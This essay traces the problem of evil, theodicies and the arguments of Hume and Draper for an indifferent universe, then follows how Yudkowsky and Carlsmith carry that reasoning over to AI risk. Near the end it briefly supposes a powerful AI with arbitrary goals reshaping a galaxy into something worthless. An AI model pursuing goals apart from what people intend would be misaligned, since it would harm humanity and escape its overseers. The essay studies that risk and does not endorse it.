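# The problem of evil and distrust of unguided outcomes in AI

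## The problem of evil, theodicy and providence

The problem of evil is the question of how an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God could permit the world's suffering. Philosophers and theologians have argued over it since antiquity, mostly to decide whether such a God exists. The answer also affects what people can reasonably expect of the future. Belief that a good God governs the world gives people a reason to think that history will end well, whatever happens on the way. If they conclude from the suffering that nobody governs the world, they lose that reason, which raises the question of what grounds anyone has for expecting artificial intelligence to turn out well.

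Two writers on AI risk have given the problem of evil much attention: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed Yudkowsky's outlook in a January 2024 essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. Carlsmith treats disbelief in the "Three O" God (omnipotent, omniscient and omnibenevolent) as the easy first step towards a wider mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, which he calls deep atheism. The absence of such a God removes one reason to expect AI to go well, but it does not show that AI will go badly. Carlsmith points out that people can still come to trust parents, institutions or natural processes on the evidence of how they behave.

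### The argument from evil

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* gives a compact version of the argument, which in slightly simpler words runs:

1. If God exists, God is omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect.
2. An omnipotent being has the power to eliminate all evil.
3. An omniscient being knows of every evil.
4. A morally perfect being wants to eliminate all evil.
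5. Evil exists.
6. If God and evil both exist, God lacks the power to eliminate the evil, or the knowledge of it, or the wish to be rid of it.
7. Therefore God does not exist.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about the fourth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* suggests that God might have a morally sufficient reason for allowing evil, just as a loving mother has one for letting a doctor hurt her daughter with a needle to protect her against polio. But the mother needs the needle because she cannot change how polio spreads or how skin feels pain, and an omnipotent God could change both. God's reason would therefore have to be a good that logically cannot exist without the evil, or at least without the risk of it.

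In this literature, evil includes more than wickedness. *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts any harm to a sentient creature, even a toothache, along with injustice, wrongdoing and early death. Moral evil is harm done by the choices of agents, such as murder. Natural evil is harm from causes that involve no choice, such as disease, predation and disaster. The entry classes deaths from lung cancer caused by smoking as moral evils, along with earthquake deaths that result from careless planners building on a fault. A flood caused by pollution is still a natural evil if the polluters could not reasonably have foreseen it. By the same test, a disaster caused by an AI system would be a moral evil to the extent that its makers could reasonably have foreseen it.

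The seven-step argument is a logical version of the problem of evil, meant to show that God and evil logically cannot both exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended an argument of this type in 1955, but few now think that it succeeds. *Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences* quotes Brian Leftow, who wrote in 2012 that philosophers widely concede that the purely deductive versions are dead, and who credited the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga with killing them.

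An evidential version claims only that the evil we find makes God's existence unlikely, so it can use details that a logical version ignores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a billion units of suffering, first spread over trillions of people who are otherwise ecstatically happy, and then all borne by one innocent person. The total is the same, but only the second case looks like serious evidence against a good God. Philosophers disagree about how strong the evidence is in the actual world. Leftow thinks the evidential versions are nearly defeated too, while the Stanford entry concludes that they make God's existence very improbable. Some evidential versions compare theism with a rival, such as the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that the workings of the world result from neither goodwill nor ill will towards living things.

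Believers have answered the problem of evil with theodicies and defences. A theodicy gives the good reasons for which God permits evil, and it has to be plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means it must fit common sense, accepted science and ordinary moral principles. A defence makes the weaker claim that God and evil could both exist, and it does not require knowing God's actual reasons. In his defence, Plantinga supposes that every free person God might create would do wrong at least once, and that Satan and his cohorts cause earthquakes and diseases. If both suppositions are even possible, however unlikely, God and evil are compatible and the logical argument fails. But this shows almost nothing about whether God *probably* exists. In a wider sense, a theodicy is any account, religious or secular, on which the world's harms serve an assured good.

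### Six standard replies

The best-known response to the problem of evil appeals to free will. It holds that God wanted creatures who could choose between good and evil, and that even an omnipotent being cannot make someone freely choose the good, so a world with such creatures carries the risk of murder. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that drops a can in the recycling bin because of its program. The robot deserves no praise, and neither would people whom God had programmed to be good.

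John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, argued in 1966 that God designed the world as a place for "soul-making", where people form their characters by facing hardship. Nobody could become brave, for instance, in a world without danger.

A more general reply is that some evils are necessary parts of a greater good, just as the frustration of working on a hard problem is part of the satisfaction of solving it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who coined the word theodicy in 1710, took this idea to its extreme and held that God had chosen the best of all possible worlds, evils included.

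For Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, evil is the absence of a good that ought to be there. Blindness, for example, is a lack of sight in a creature whose nature is to see. Evil is therefore not a thing that God created. This account does not explain why God allows the absence, and Augustine also appealed to free will.

Marilyn Adams, an American philosopher and theologian, argued that God can compensate people after death for what they suffered in life. In her view, a murdered child who comes to see God face to face gains a good so great that no earthly suffering is comparable to it. The child can then regard her life as a great good to her, despite how it ended.

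The sixth reply, which philosophers have developed into sceptical theism, is that God may have reasons hidden from us. A beginner at chess who sees no point in one of Garry Kasparov's moves should not infer that it has none. William Alston argued in 1996 that people are at least as poorly equipped to discern God's reasons as the beginner is to discern Kasparov's.

### Which replies cover natural evil

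Free will alone does not explain natural evil, and for Carlsmith the suffering of wild animals is the simplest case against a good God. Deer were burning alive in forest fires millions of years ago, before there were humans to misuse their freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* argues that human wrongdoing lies behind more disease and poverty than people suppose, because greed and war use up effort that might have overcome them, but it grants that some natural evil remains unexplained. C. S. Lewis and Plantinga suggested that evil spirits may be at work in nature. This is acceptable as part of a defence, which only has to be possible, but it fails as a theodicy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it extremely improbable.

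Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, argues that people can choose to harm or protect one another only if they know how harm comes about, and that they learn this by seeing what disease, fire and poison do. Natural evil would then be necessary for serious moral choice. The argument is somewhat plausible for a plague from which survivors learn hygiene. It is harder to apply to fires that burned before there were people to learn from them.

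Soul-making better explains human illness, which can bring out courage in a patient and compassion in a family. But illness also kills infants before they can form a character, and it leaves some adults in too much pain to grow. Soul-making also doesn't explain animal pain. God could have made a world with only people, or people and herbivores, as the Stanford entry notes, and left out the millions of years of predation.

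The greater-good reply can in principle cover any natural evil, usually by appealing to the laws of nature. Creatures cannot plan or act unless the world behaves regularly, and the regularities that let people cook with fire also let forests burn. The Stanford entry objects that God could often intervene without anyone noticing, for example to prevent the earthquake that killed around 800,000 people in China in 1556. God could also have kept the same physics but changed the link between nerves and feeling, so that sufferers could switch off pain that served no purpose. These objections are strong because they concern an omnipotent being, for whom neither change would be too difficult.

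The other three replies extend to natural evil without much adjustment. A diseased organ lacks a good that belongs to it, just as a cruel will does. Victims of an earthquake can be compensated after death as well as victims of a massacre, although animals can be compensated only if they too have a life to come. The appeal to hidden reasons can cover every evil because it doesn't specify a reason that might fail to fit the case, but this also means that no particular instance of suffering could count against it.

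### Providence and unguided outcomes

Providence is God's care and government of the world, by which God directs it to a good end. In *Providence*, the theologian David Fergusson describes a benevolent oversight of nature, history and the circumstances of each person's life. Judaism also has the idea. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Providence* defines it as God's guidance or care of his creatures, including the supervision of human acts and fitting retribution for them. Doctrines of providence differ considerably on how closely God controls events.

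Trusting providence differs from explaining evil. An explanation gives God's reason for allowing something that has happened. Trust is an attitude towards God that extends to what has yet to happen, and a believer can have it without an explanation. According to Fergusson, the seventh-century Greek theologian Maximus the Confessor taught that people who cannot understand every detail of the unfolding story can still place their faith in God's wise oversight. Plantinga, a modern example, believes in God but admits that he cannot see why God permits particular horrors. He finds most theodicies "tepid, shallow and ultimately frivolous", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

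An explanation can also fail to produce trust. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan refuses heaven in protest at the suffering of children, and would refuse it even if God's reasons turned out to be sound. His position is a form of antitheodicy, the refusal by believers or unbelievers to justify suffering by the good it is said to serve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the theoretical problem of evil from an experiential one, the difficulty of continuing to love and trust God in the face of suffering. Plantinga thought that the experiential problem called for pastoral care and that philosophy would be of little use.

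A defence gives no grounds for expectations about the future, because it shows only that God and evil could coexist. Even a successful theodicy for the Black Death, which killed somewhere between 75 and 200 million people, would be no assurance against another plague. If God had good reason to permit the first, God may have good reason to permit a second. Trust in providence concerns how history ultimately turns out, and it seems to need a God with power as well as goodwill. Rabbi Harold Kushner, in *When Bad Things Happen to Good People* (1981), answered the problem of evil by giving up God's omnipotence. Kushner's God feels the pain of those who suffer but cannot prevent it, and it is hard to see how such a God could guarantee the outcome of history.

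An outcome is unguided if no one able and willing to secure a good result steered towards it. If there is no providence, the extinction of the dinosaurs was unguided. With AI, people can try to do the steering themselves. A central part of that work is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis does not predict which goals developers will produce, but if it is true, a system's intelligence alone is no reason to expect that the system will be benevolent.

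## How suffering counts as evidence for an indifferent universe

David Hume made the classic case for an indifferent universe in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death. Of the book's three main speakers, Cleanthes believes that a designer with a mind something like ours made nature, Demea holds that God is beyond human understanding, and Philo, a sceptic, mostly argues against Cleanthes. In Part XI, Philo asks whether someone with no prior belief in a good God could find grounds for that belief by looking at the world.

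### Hume's four hypotheses

Philo traces most natural evil to four features of the world. Animals feel pain as well as pleasure. Nature runs by general laws, and nobody intervenes when those laws are about to hurt someone. Creatures have only just enough strength and skill to get by. And the parts of nature are badly adjusted, so the winds that carry rain and move ships also rise into hurricanes. As far as Philo can see, a powerful creator could have changed any of these features. But he doesn't assert this, because he thinks the claim is too presumptuous for creatures as ignorant as we are.

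Philo then lists four hypotheses about the first causes of the universe. They might be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between goodness and malice, or neither good nor malicious. He argues that a mixture of happiness and misery can never prove a cause that is purely good or purely evil. A war between good and evil powers, which the ancient Manichaeans believed in, would explain the mixture well, but Philo would expect it to disturb the laws of nature, which are uniform. He therefore favours the last hypothesis, that the source of the world has "no more regard to good above ill than to heat above cold".

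Philo concedes that if people had good reason to think God benevolent before they looked at the world, its ills would not overturn that belief, since they might be compatible with God's benevolence in some way unknown to us. But he denies that anyone could start from the ills and infer that God is benevolent.

*Skeptical Demonism* (Morriston, 2014) turns this into an explicit comparison of probabilities by imagining three visitors to our world. All of them know beforehand that it has a single creator of the greatest possible power and intelligence, who likes variety, and that it contains creatures who can feel pleasure and pain under steady natural laws. One has also heard that the creator is perfectly malicious, and she is astonished to find sunsets, babies' smiles and Beethoven. Another has heard that the creator is perfectly benevolent, and he is surprised by the amount of misery. The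 third has heard nothing about the creator's character and finds roughly what he expected, because creatures who can feel pain will sometimes get hurt in a world of general laws. He then notices that this mixture of good and bad is much more likely if the creator is indifferent than if the creator is benevolent or malicious. He should not accept that the creator is benevolent unless he has some other reason to believe it.

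This conclusion is weaker than Philo's because the visitor has compared only three hypotheses. He has not ruled out a single creator of mixed character, who could be kind in some ways and cruel in others while keeping the laws of nature perfectly steady. Morriston leaves that possibility open and remarks that it would be another reason not to accept perfect benevolence.

### Draper's argument from pain and pleasure

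Morriston's argument draws on the American philosopher Paul Draper, who published an influential modern version of Hume's challenge in 1989. Draper compares theism with the hypothesis of indifference. His version of the hypothesis rules out only the goodwill or ill will of non-human persons, so it is true if there is no creator, and also if there is a creator who takes no interest in how creatures fare.

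Draper's evidence is the way pain and pleasure are connected with survival and reproduction. Pain is biologically useful, in his sense, when it helps an organism to survive or reproduce, as the pain of a burn does when it makes a child snatch her hand from a stove. He divides what we observe into three parts:

- O1: Moral agents, such as adult humans, feel pain and pleasure that we know to be biologically useful.
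- O2: Sentient creatures that are not moral agents, such as animals, feel useful pain and pleasure too.
- O3: Sentient creatures also feel pain and pleasure that we do not know to be useful, such as the pain of an untreatable cancer.

Hearts and lungs help organisms to survive and reproduce. If nobody arranged pain and pleasure for good or ill, we should expect them to do the same. Theism gives a reason to expect something else because, unlike hearts and lungs, pain is bad in itself and pleasure is good in itself. A benevolent God would care who felt them and how much. An omnipotent God could also have protected bodies without pain, and so would need a moral reason to use it.

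Such a reason is harder to find for the suffering of animals, which make no moral choices. Useless pain is unsurprising if nervous systems evolved to signal injury and cannot turn pain off when it stops being useful. If God were responsible for pain, we might expect it to follow some moral pattern, such as falling mainly on people it would improve, but it does not appear to.

For any hypothesis h, the probability of all three observations together is

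P(O1 | h) × P(O2 | h and O1) × P(O3 | h, O1 and O2).

Modest differences therefore multiply. If, for illustration, each of the three observations were half as likely under theism as under indifference, all three together would be one-eighth as likely.

Charles Darwin had already explained why natural selection would lead to this pattern. In *My Religious Belief*, the section of his autobiography on religion, he observed that pain helps an animal guard against sudden danger, but prolonged pain depresses the animal and makes it less active. Pleasure can continue for a long time without these effects. Natural selection should therefore produce animals that are guided mostly by pleasure and feel pain mainly in emergencies.

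Philosophers still dispute Draper's comparison. In *Theism, The Hypothesis of Indifference, and the Biological Role of Pain*, Howard-Snyder (1994) examined each argument for it and concluded that they fail. Peter van Inwagen (1991) offered a story in which God could make animals as complex as ours only by allowing about as much suffering or by constantly breaking the laws of nature, and in which a world that irregular would be at least as defective as one with that much suffering. *Defending the Hypothesis of Indifference* defends Draper against van Inwagen and William Alston. Morriston argues that an account of God's reasons weakens this kind of argument only if it is quite likely to be true given theism, whereas van Inwagen said only that his story is true for all anyone knows.

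### Animals that suffered before there were humans

In a comparison of this kind, the free-will reply makes murder less surprising under theism, but it does nothing to make parasites less surprising.

In a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray on 22 May 1860, Darwin wrote that there seemed to him "too much misery in the world". He could not persuade himself that a good and omnipotent God had deliberately created the Ichneumonidae to feed inside living caterpillars, or that a cat should play with mice. The Ichneumonidae are wasps that lay their eggs in or on other insects, which the larvae then eat alive. The wasps are a vivid example, but the mouse is a better one because nobody is sure that a caterpillar feels anything.

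Suffering of this kind is also very old. Jonbäck (2021), in *The Sceptical Response to the Existential Problem of Systemic Suffering*, quotes the philosopher Robert Francescotti, who points out that the first mammals appeared over 200 million years before *Homo sapiens* and the first vertebrates over 500 million years ago. For nearly all of that time, human choices could not have been to blame. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that animals often suffer greatly without any moral improvement, and asked what advantage there could be in millions of them suffering "throughout almost endless time". Natural selection, which eventually produced human beings, works partly through this suffering, which is why the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa calls it systemic evil.

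Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart attribute the state of nature to fallen angels. Such angels would make predation unsurprising, but this explanation helps theism only to the extent that they are probable if God exists. If that probability were 0.02, for example, the angels could add at most 0.02 to the probability of the evidence under theism.

Vitale (2011), in *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God*, finds a related weakness in theodicies for the worst human suffering. He argues that the standard kinds that would clear God of blame if they were true are implausible, because they overestimate how far humans can bear the main responsibility for horrors and are developed with too little attention to whether they fit Darwinian evolution.

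The wasps did not make Darwin an atheist. He told Gray that he was bewildered and could not be content to regard the universe, and especially human nature, as the result of brute force. He was inclined to think that someone had designed the laws of nature and left the details, good or bad, to something like chance, though this did not satisfy him either. A creator who left the details to chance would give people little assurance about any particular outcome.

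### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much evidence of this kind could matter. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that the only two possibilities are benevolent guidance and indifference, and that someone begins by thinking them equally probable. Suppose also that a world with our mixture of happiness and suffering has a probability of 0.02 under guidance and 0.20 under indifference. Both figures are low because each hypothesis is compatible with many other worlds, but only the ratio between them affects the result. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of guidance, given the mixture, is

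(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.01 / 0.11 = 1/11,

or about 0.09. The probability of indifference is the remaining 10/11.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. Someone who at first thought guidance 100 times as probable as indifference would still think it 10 times as probable after considering the suffering. This is Philo's concession expressed in numbers. Darwin's feeling that so wonderful a universe could not be the work of brute force also belongs in the starting odds, but it is at best a reason to believe in a designer, who need not be kind.

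Now take some future development, such as the arrival of very advanced AI. Let p be the probability that it turns out well if the universe is indifferent, and suppose that under benevolent guidance a good outcome has a probability of 0.99. Then

P(good outcome) = P(guidance) × 0.99 + P(indifference) × p.

If the probability of guidance is 1 in 11, the chance of a good outcome is about 0.91 when p is 0.9 and about 0.36 when p is 0.3. The table compares these results with the chances the same person would have given before considering suffering.

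| p | Chance of a good outcome before considering suffering | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

How much a person's expectations fall when they give up belief in providence depends on how well they already thought things tend to go without guidance. The argument from suffering removes a near-guarantee of good outcomes, but it doesn't settle how likely those outcomes are without providence. Even in an indifferent universe, people can expect a well-tested bridge to stay up and most gamblers to lose to the casino. Estimating the chance that AI goes well without guidance therefore requires looking at AI. Yudkowsky believes the universe is indifferent and thinks this chance is very low, but he needs further arguments to get from the first view to the second.

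An indifferent process can even produce a good result overall, as Darwin thought natural selection had. In his autobiography he judged that happiness decidedly outweighs misery among sentient beings, though he admitted that this would be very hard to prove. He attributed this surplus of happiness to their everyday use of pleasure as a guide. If he was wrong and misery prevails, that is some evidence about what unguided processes produce. It would not apply directly to AI, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have aims.

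The figure of 0.99 may be too high, because providence might secure the final outcome of history without preventing disasters along the way. In that case, people would lose less by ceasing to believe in providence.

### Sceptical theism and the chess master

Sceptical theists object to the figure of 0.02 because they deny that humans can tell how likely our mixture of good and evil would be if God existed.

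Philosophers first developed the view in reply to William Rowe, who in 1979 described a fawn that is caught in a forest fire and lies in agony for days before it dies. Rowe argued that since nobody can find a good that would justify God in permitting this, there is probably none, and so God probably does not exist. Stephen Wykstra called the step from "we see no reason" to "there is probably no reason" a noseeum inference, and proposed a test for it. *Evidential Arguments from Evil* quotes the test as saying that people who see no X are entitled to say there appears to be no X only if they would be likely to see one if it were there. A glance into a garage, for example, can rule out a car but not fleas. Wykstra thought that God's understanding exceeds ours roughly as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's, so we would not see most of God's reasons.

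Justin McBrayer later argued that the test is mistaken because good inductive evidence often fails conditions like it. Wykstra and Perrine defended the test against his main counterexample in *Foundations of skeptical theism*. *The parent analogy* (2016) criticizes the comparison with a parent, arguing that the amount of inscrutable evil in the world is not what the comparison would lead us to expect.

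Michael Bergmann put the sceptical part of sceptical theism into four theses, which Jonbäck sets out. We have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are representative of all the possible goods there are. The same holds for possible evils, and for the logical connections that might make it necessary to permit some evil for the sake of a good. Finally, we have no good reason to think that our impression of how good or bad a complicated situation is reflects its real value. If Bergmann is right, we cannot say that God probably lacks a reason for permitting the world's suffering. Sceptical theists conclude that the probability of that suffering under theism is inscrutable, rather than low, high or middling, and that nobody should put a number on it.

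This would block Draper's argument as well as Rowe's, even though Draper makes no noseeum inference. Morriston does not think it succeeds. A perfectly benevolent being wants creatures to be happy, and this alone is a strong reason to expect a happier world than ours. Something unknown to us might make our world less surprising, but it might equally make it even more surprising, and Morriston thinks these possibilities cancel out. He is asking how strongly a reasonable person should expect something given the evidence she has, which does not require surveying every possible good and evil. Someone who knows only that a landlord hates noise should expect a quiet building, even though the landlord might have an unknown reason to accept noisy tenants. Bergmann's defenders can still doubt that the unknowns cancel out, since nobody has any information about their relative size.

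The chess analogy, in which God's reasons are as hard to follow as Kasparov's moves, raises the same disagreement. Carlsmith answers that a beginner can excuse bad-looking moves if they know the player is Kasparov, but if the player might be a random move generator, such moves are evidence that it is. They are strong evidence once the queen and rooks are lost with still no hint of a strategy. Suppose that one in four of Kasparov's moves looks bad to the beginner, and three in four of the generator's. If we treat the moves as independent, each bad-looking move triples the odds in favour of the generator, and five in a row multiply them by 243. Moves that look good would shift the odds back towards Kasparov.

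A sceptical theist can reply that nobody has grounds for figures like these in the case of God. People know roughly how a grandmaster's play looks to beginners because they have watched many games and seen who won, but nobody has watched God make other worlds. The reply has some force, but it also removes the analogy's reassurance, since beginners trust Kasparov's puzzling moves because of his record of winning.

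### The cost of hidden reasons

Morriston illustrates the problem with appealing to hidden reasons by inventing a "skeptical demonist", who believes that a perfectly malicious Demon rules the universe. When told that the world contains too much happiness for that, the demonist answers that the Demon's reasons are beyond us. Perhaps the Demon lets people love one another because heartbreak is impossible without love, or lets them be happy in this life because the memory will make them suffer more in the next. If hidden reasons stop suffering from counting against a benevolent ruler, they also stop happiness from counting against a malicious one. A recovery from illness or a century of peace would then be no reason to trust whoever is in charge.

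Some believers go further and say that human ideas of good and bad may not apply to God. Lewis objected that if God's goodness is wholly unlike ours, calling God good says only that "God is we know not what", which gives nobody a moral reason to love or obey God. Carlsmith is not sure that this argument works, and he describes a counterexample in the spirit of some objections from Katja Grace. Someone might be devoted to whoever plays for the true winning conditions of chess, believe that means checkmate, and stay devoted after learning that it means something else. That may be right, but as long as the winning conditions are unknown, this person cannot predict which pieces the player will protect.

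Jonbäck, who defends Bergmann's theses, agrees that they cannot support optimism on their own, because they leave us unable to judge the overall value of the world. Theism does support optimism. A perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it was necessary for a greater good, so the world must be good overall, whether or not we can see how. This conclusion depends entirely on belief in God, which has to rest on something other than the observed course of events, such as revelation or a philosophical proof. For a believer with such grounds, the scepticism does not undermine a general trust in God.

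Expectations about particular events are harder to justify. The 0.02 and the 0.99 in the worked example are both estimates of what a good God would permit, so a sceptical theist who rejects the first because God's reasons are inscrutable has no obvious grounds for accepting the second. Believers might appeal to a divine promise that AI will not end in catastrophe. But then they have to assume that God could not have a hidden reason for letting people rely on a false promise, which is a claim to know something about the limits of God's reasons.

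## How the argument was extended from God to progress and intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument about unguided outcomes began with his own mistake. In his 2008 essay *Beyond the Reach of God*, he writes that optimism had misled him and that he invented a thought experiment to destroy it. He traced the optimism to a reluctance to accept that the future could really go wrong. Even in bad times, he had kept something like a feeling, never an explicit belief, that everything would be all right in the end.

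He had stopped believing in God long before. His explanation is that people can give up belief in God but keep expectations that only God would have justified.

### The threshold of horror

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembers what it was like to have a higher authority who took care of things he couldn't handle himself. The God of his childhood did not do everything for people, and nobody expected God to bring them lemonade from the refrigerator. Yudkowsky still thinks a benevolent being might hold back in this way, because if every wish came true at once, people would never have to plan, act or think.

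But he also assumed that God would intervene at some point. Loving parents who want their child to become self-reliant will still pull a toddler out of the path of a car. So there must be some threshold of horror at which God intervenes, even if nobody can say exactly where it is. Yudkowsky's example of a horror beyond that threshold is true death, the annihilation of a mind. He regards the idea of a God who never intervenes, however bad things get, as an attempt to protect belief in God from refutation.

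He himself calls this a child's idea of God, and many theologians would reject it because they hold that God may permit any horror on earth and put things right after death. Some readers also questioned his example, because some schools of Buddhism accept annihilation and Judaism pays little attention to the afterlife. But the argument requires only the assumption that a world governed by a good God would exclude some outcomes entirely, wherever the threshold lies.

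### A world with no God in its rules

Yudkowsky uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, to picture a world that excludes nothing. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with three living neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The game can carry out any computation that a computer can, despite its simple rules. Yudkowsky infers that a large enough grid could contain sentient beings. People who think that consciousness requires an immaterial soul will reject this inference, but they can still imagine a world that runs on fixed rules.

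If someone ran such a program to torture its inhabitants, an omnipresent God could intervene by altering the computer's transistors. Yudkowsky therefore asks only what follows mathematically from a given starting grid and these rules. God could not change that answer without doing something logically impossible.

In the world the answer describes, each step depends only on the one before. People fall ill because viruses happened to evolve, and they learn nothing from being ill. The equivalent of Genghis Khan can murder a million people, grow rich and live more happily than most, without being punished. His victims call for help, but they survive only if the right cells happen to be alive.

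Yudkowsky then asks whether this world is starting to sound familiar. His thought experiment compares a universe with God to one without, so that readers can notice which of their expectations belong to each. It cannot show that we live in the universe without God. To show that, he needs the kind of evidence that led Hume's Philo to conclude that the first cause is indifferent.

People can easily draw too much from the comparison, because even an indifferent universe is predictable in many ways. Most parents protect their children, for example, though no law of physics is about children. One reader added that a universe governed by physical laws also restrains wicked people. Hitler had to build tanks before he could use them, which gave the Allies time to prepare.

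### What is "not allowed", and who prevents it?

Yudkowsky thinks many atheists still reason as if certain things were not allowed to happen. He asks what would have happened if Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier and a different sperm had fertilized the egg. People often answer that someone else would have taken Hitler's place and the Second World War would have happened anyway. Yudkowsky suspects they find it intolerable for millions of lives to depend on so small an event. From his own reading, he thinks Hitler's personality drove much of what happened, often against his generals' advice.

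A reader objected that John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1919, when hardly anyone had heard of Hitler, that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to another war. Yudkowsky replied that he was not claiming Germany would have remained peaceful, only that the century would have gone very differently. The objection is still useful because people can come to believe a war was inevitable by studying the treaty, not only by wanting history to make sense.

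The essay's test is to take a disaster that seems out of the question and ask who or what would prevent it. Yudkowsky had once believed in this way that the extinction of humanity was not allowed. He names three things that people who call themselves rationalists may trust too much:

- Positive-sum games, meaning interactions from which everyone can gain, such as trade. People who trust in them think that history cannot turn from general gain to general loss.
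- Democracy. They think that modern liberal democracies will never legalize torture.
- Technology. They think that no new invention could do more harm than all the good that technology has done so far.

Such people can admit that bad things happen here and there. Their trust becomes what Yudkowsky calls "sacred" when they assume that the thing they trust cannot lead to anything really bad, or at least not without some compensation. He applies this to his own side as well. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently rational person must be able to escape any danger is trusting rationality in the same way, even though a twelfth-century peasant could not have escaped death by understanding it.

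Sometimes people have a good answer when asked who would prevent a disaster. Judges and voters can stop a government from legalizing torture, and regulators can keep a dangerous drug off the market. People fail the test when they have no such answer, or when their answer does not fit the case. For example, engineers have made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes, but nobody could study an accident that had killed everyone. Technology's good record is therefore weaker evidence about inventions that could cause human extinction.

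Yudkowsky presents the test as a step to take before estimating probabilities. He says that people who cannot imagine even one lawful universe in which a dreadful thing happens are not yet ready to argue about how likely it is. One reader replied that he would still want positive arguments before assigning a large probability to the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky called this fair enough, but added that no amount of argument would convince someone who felt certain that everything would be all right.

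Another reader applied the test to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, which Yudkowsky recommends in the essay. If nothing is forbidden, the people who revive the frozen might do so to torture them. A defender of cryonics replied that the question was still one of probability and that the odds looked good, but people who trust democracy can defend it in the same way.

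A neutral universe can also be improved. Yudkowsky hopes people will one day make the part of the universe they can reach fairer by building in safeguards against catastrophe. They would have to start in the present world, where nobody has matched the difficulty of problems to the abilities of the people who face them. He thinks creating a superintelligence is one of these problems.

### What a benevolent designer would have built

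In his later Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky judges the world by comparing it with one a benevolent designer might have made. Fun Theory is his name for the study of questions such as how much fun the universe could contain and whether people would ever run out of it. He considers it a reply to every theodicy.

In many theodicies, hardship is necessary for freedom, responsibility or self-reliance. Yudkowsky agrees that these are valuable, but thinks our world falls short even by these standards, because a designer who valued effort could have given people challenges suited to their strength. He criticizes religious ideas of heaven on similar grounds, arguing that nobody would want to live there.

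The comparison could in principle favour God. One atheist reader said that if a fairly complete Fun Theory showed this to be the best of all possible worlds, he might have to change his mind. Another reader defended the free-will reply by arguing that Eden with the forbidden fruit is better than Eden without it, since obedience is a farce if disobedience is impossible. A third asked whether an Eden that people could leave and return to would be even better. Someone else pointed out that most religions do offer a way back. However, that only helps with evils that people have chosen. Sceptical theists would reject the whole comparison because they doubt that humans can tell what a good designer would build.

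The essays also extend the argument from God to AI. If a good life has many separate ingredients, a process that isn't guided toward them will probably fail to produce some of them, and Yudkowsky thinks the loss of even one can ruin the whole. He concludes that if a powerful mind with randomly chosen goals rearranged a galaxy, the result would very probably be worthless.

### From shallow to deep atheism

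Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* reconstructs this outlook from three components. The first is shallow atheism, the belief that no good mind made the world. The second is "scout mindset", the motivation to see things as they are rather than as one wishes they were. The third is a rule of thumb about priors, the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence in a particular case.

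A person with a scout mindset cannot dismiss a possibility just because it would be too horrible. Carlsmith accepts this and observes that it makes believers vulnerable too. Someone who is 99% confident in a good God still has to leave some probability for an evil one, which C. S. Lewis feared after his wife died. But the principle applies to all reasoning, so it does not imply that any particular thing is untrustworthy.

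Yudkowsky tells readers that they are never safe. He says that rejecting his parents' religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts to grow as a rationalist until this has happened to them. Carlsmith allows trust that rests on evidence, so he thinks careful reasoners could in principle look at the world and become 99.3% confident that all will be well. Yudkowsky came to a very different conclusion, which may be correct, but Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky tends to accuse people who read the evidence differently of refusing to face it.

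Some of this evidence is hard to dispute. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that he had felt no moment of disbelief, because he "knew what kind of universe" he lived in. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky most powerful on this subject and less convincing on the competence of people and institutions. A young man's death is a reason to doubt that anyone is protecting us from above, but it is very little evidence of whether a particular court or safety regulator does its job.

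### Why an arbitrary state of affairs is probably not good

Without a perfect God behind everything, there is no general reason to expect things to be good. Carlsmith illustrates what to expect instead with a murder that any of a million people might have committed. A detective who begins by investigating one particular man, with no evidence against him, makes an error that Yudkowsky's followers call privileging the hypothesis. Carlsmith suggests that goodness is likewise one specific possibility among many. Shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle, and it probably won't produce anything especially bad either, because that too would require a particular arrangement. Without evidence, an arbitrary state of affairs is most likely to be neither good nor evil, although an indifferent outcome can still be bad for people who needed a good one.

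He admits that this argument is far from rigorous. One difficulty is that its conclusion depends on a person's ethics. If goodness is the absence of suffering, almost every arrangement of sand is good, because sand doesn't suffer. Ethical views that focus on suffering are therefore optimistic on this question, despite their gloomy reputation and their pessimism about the actual world. The argument leads to pessimism only for people like Yudkowsky, whose idea of a good future has many requirements.

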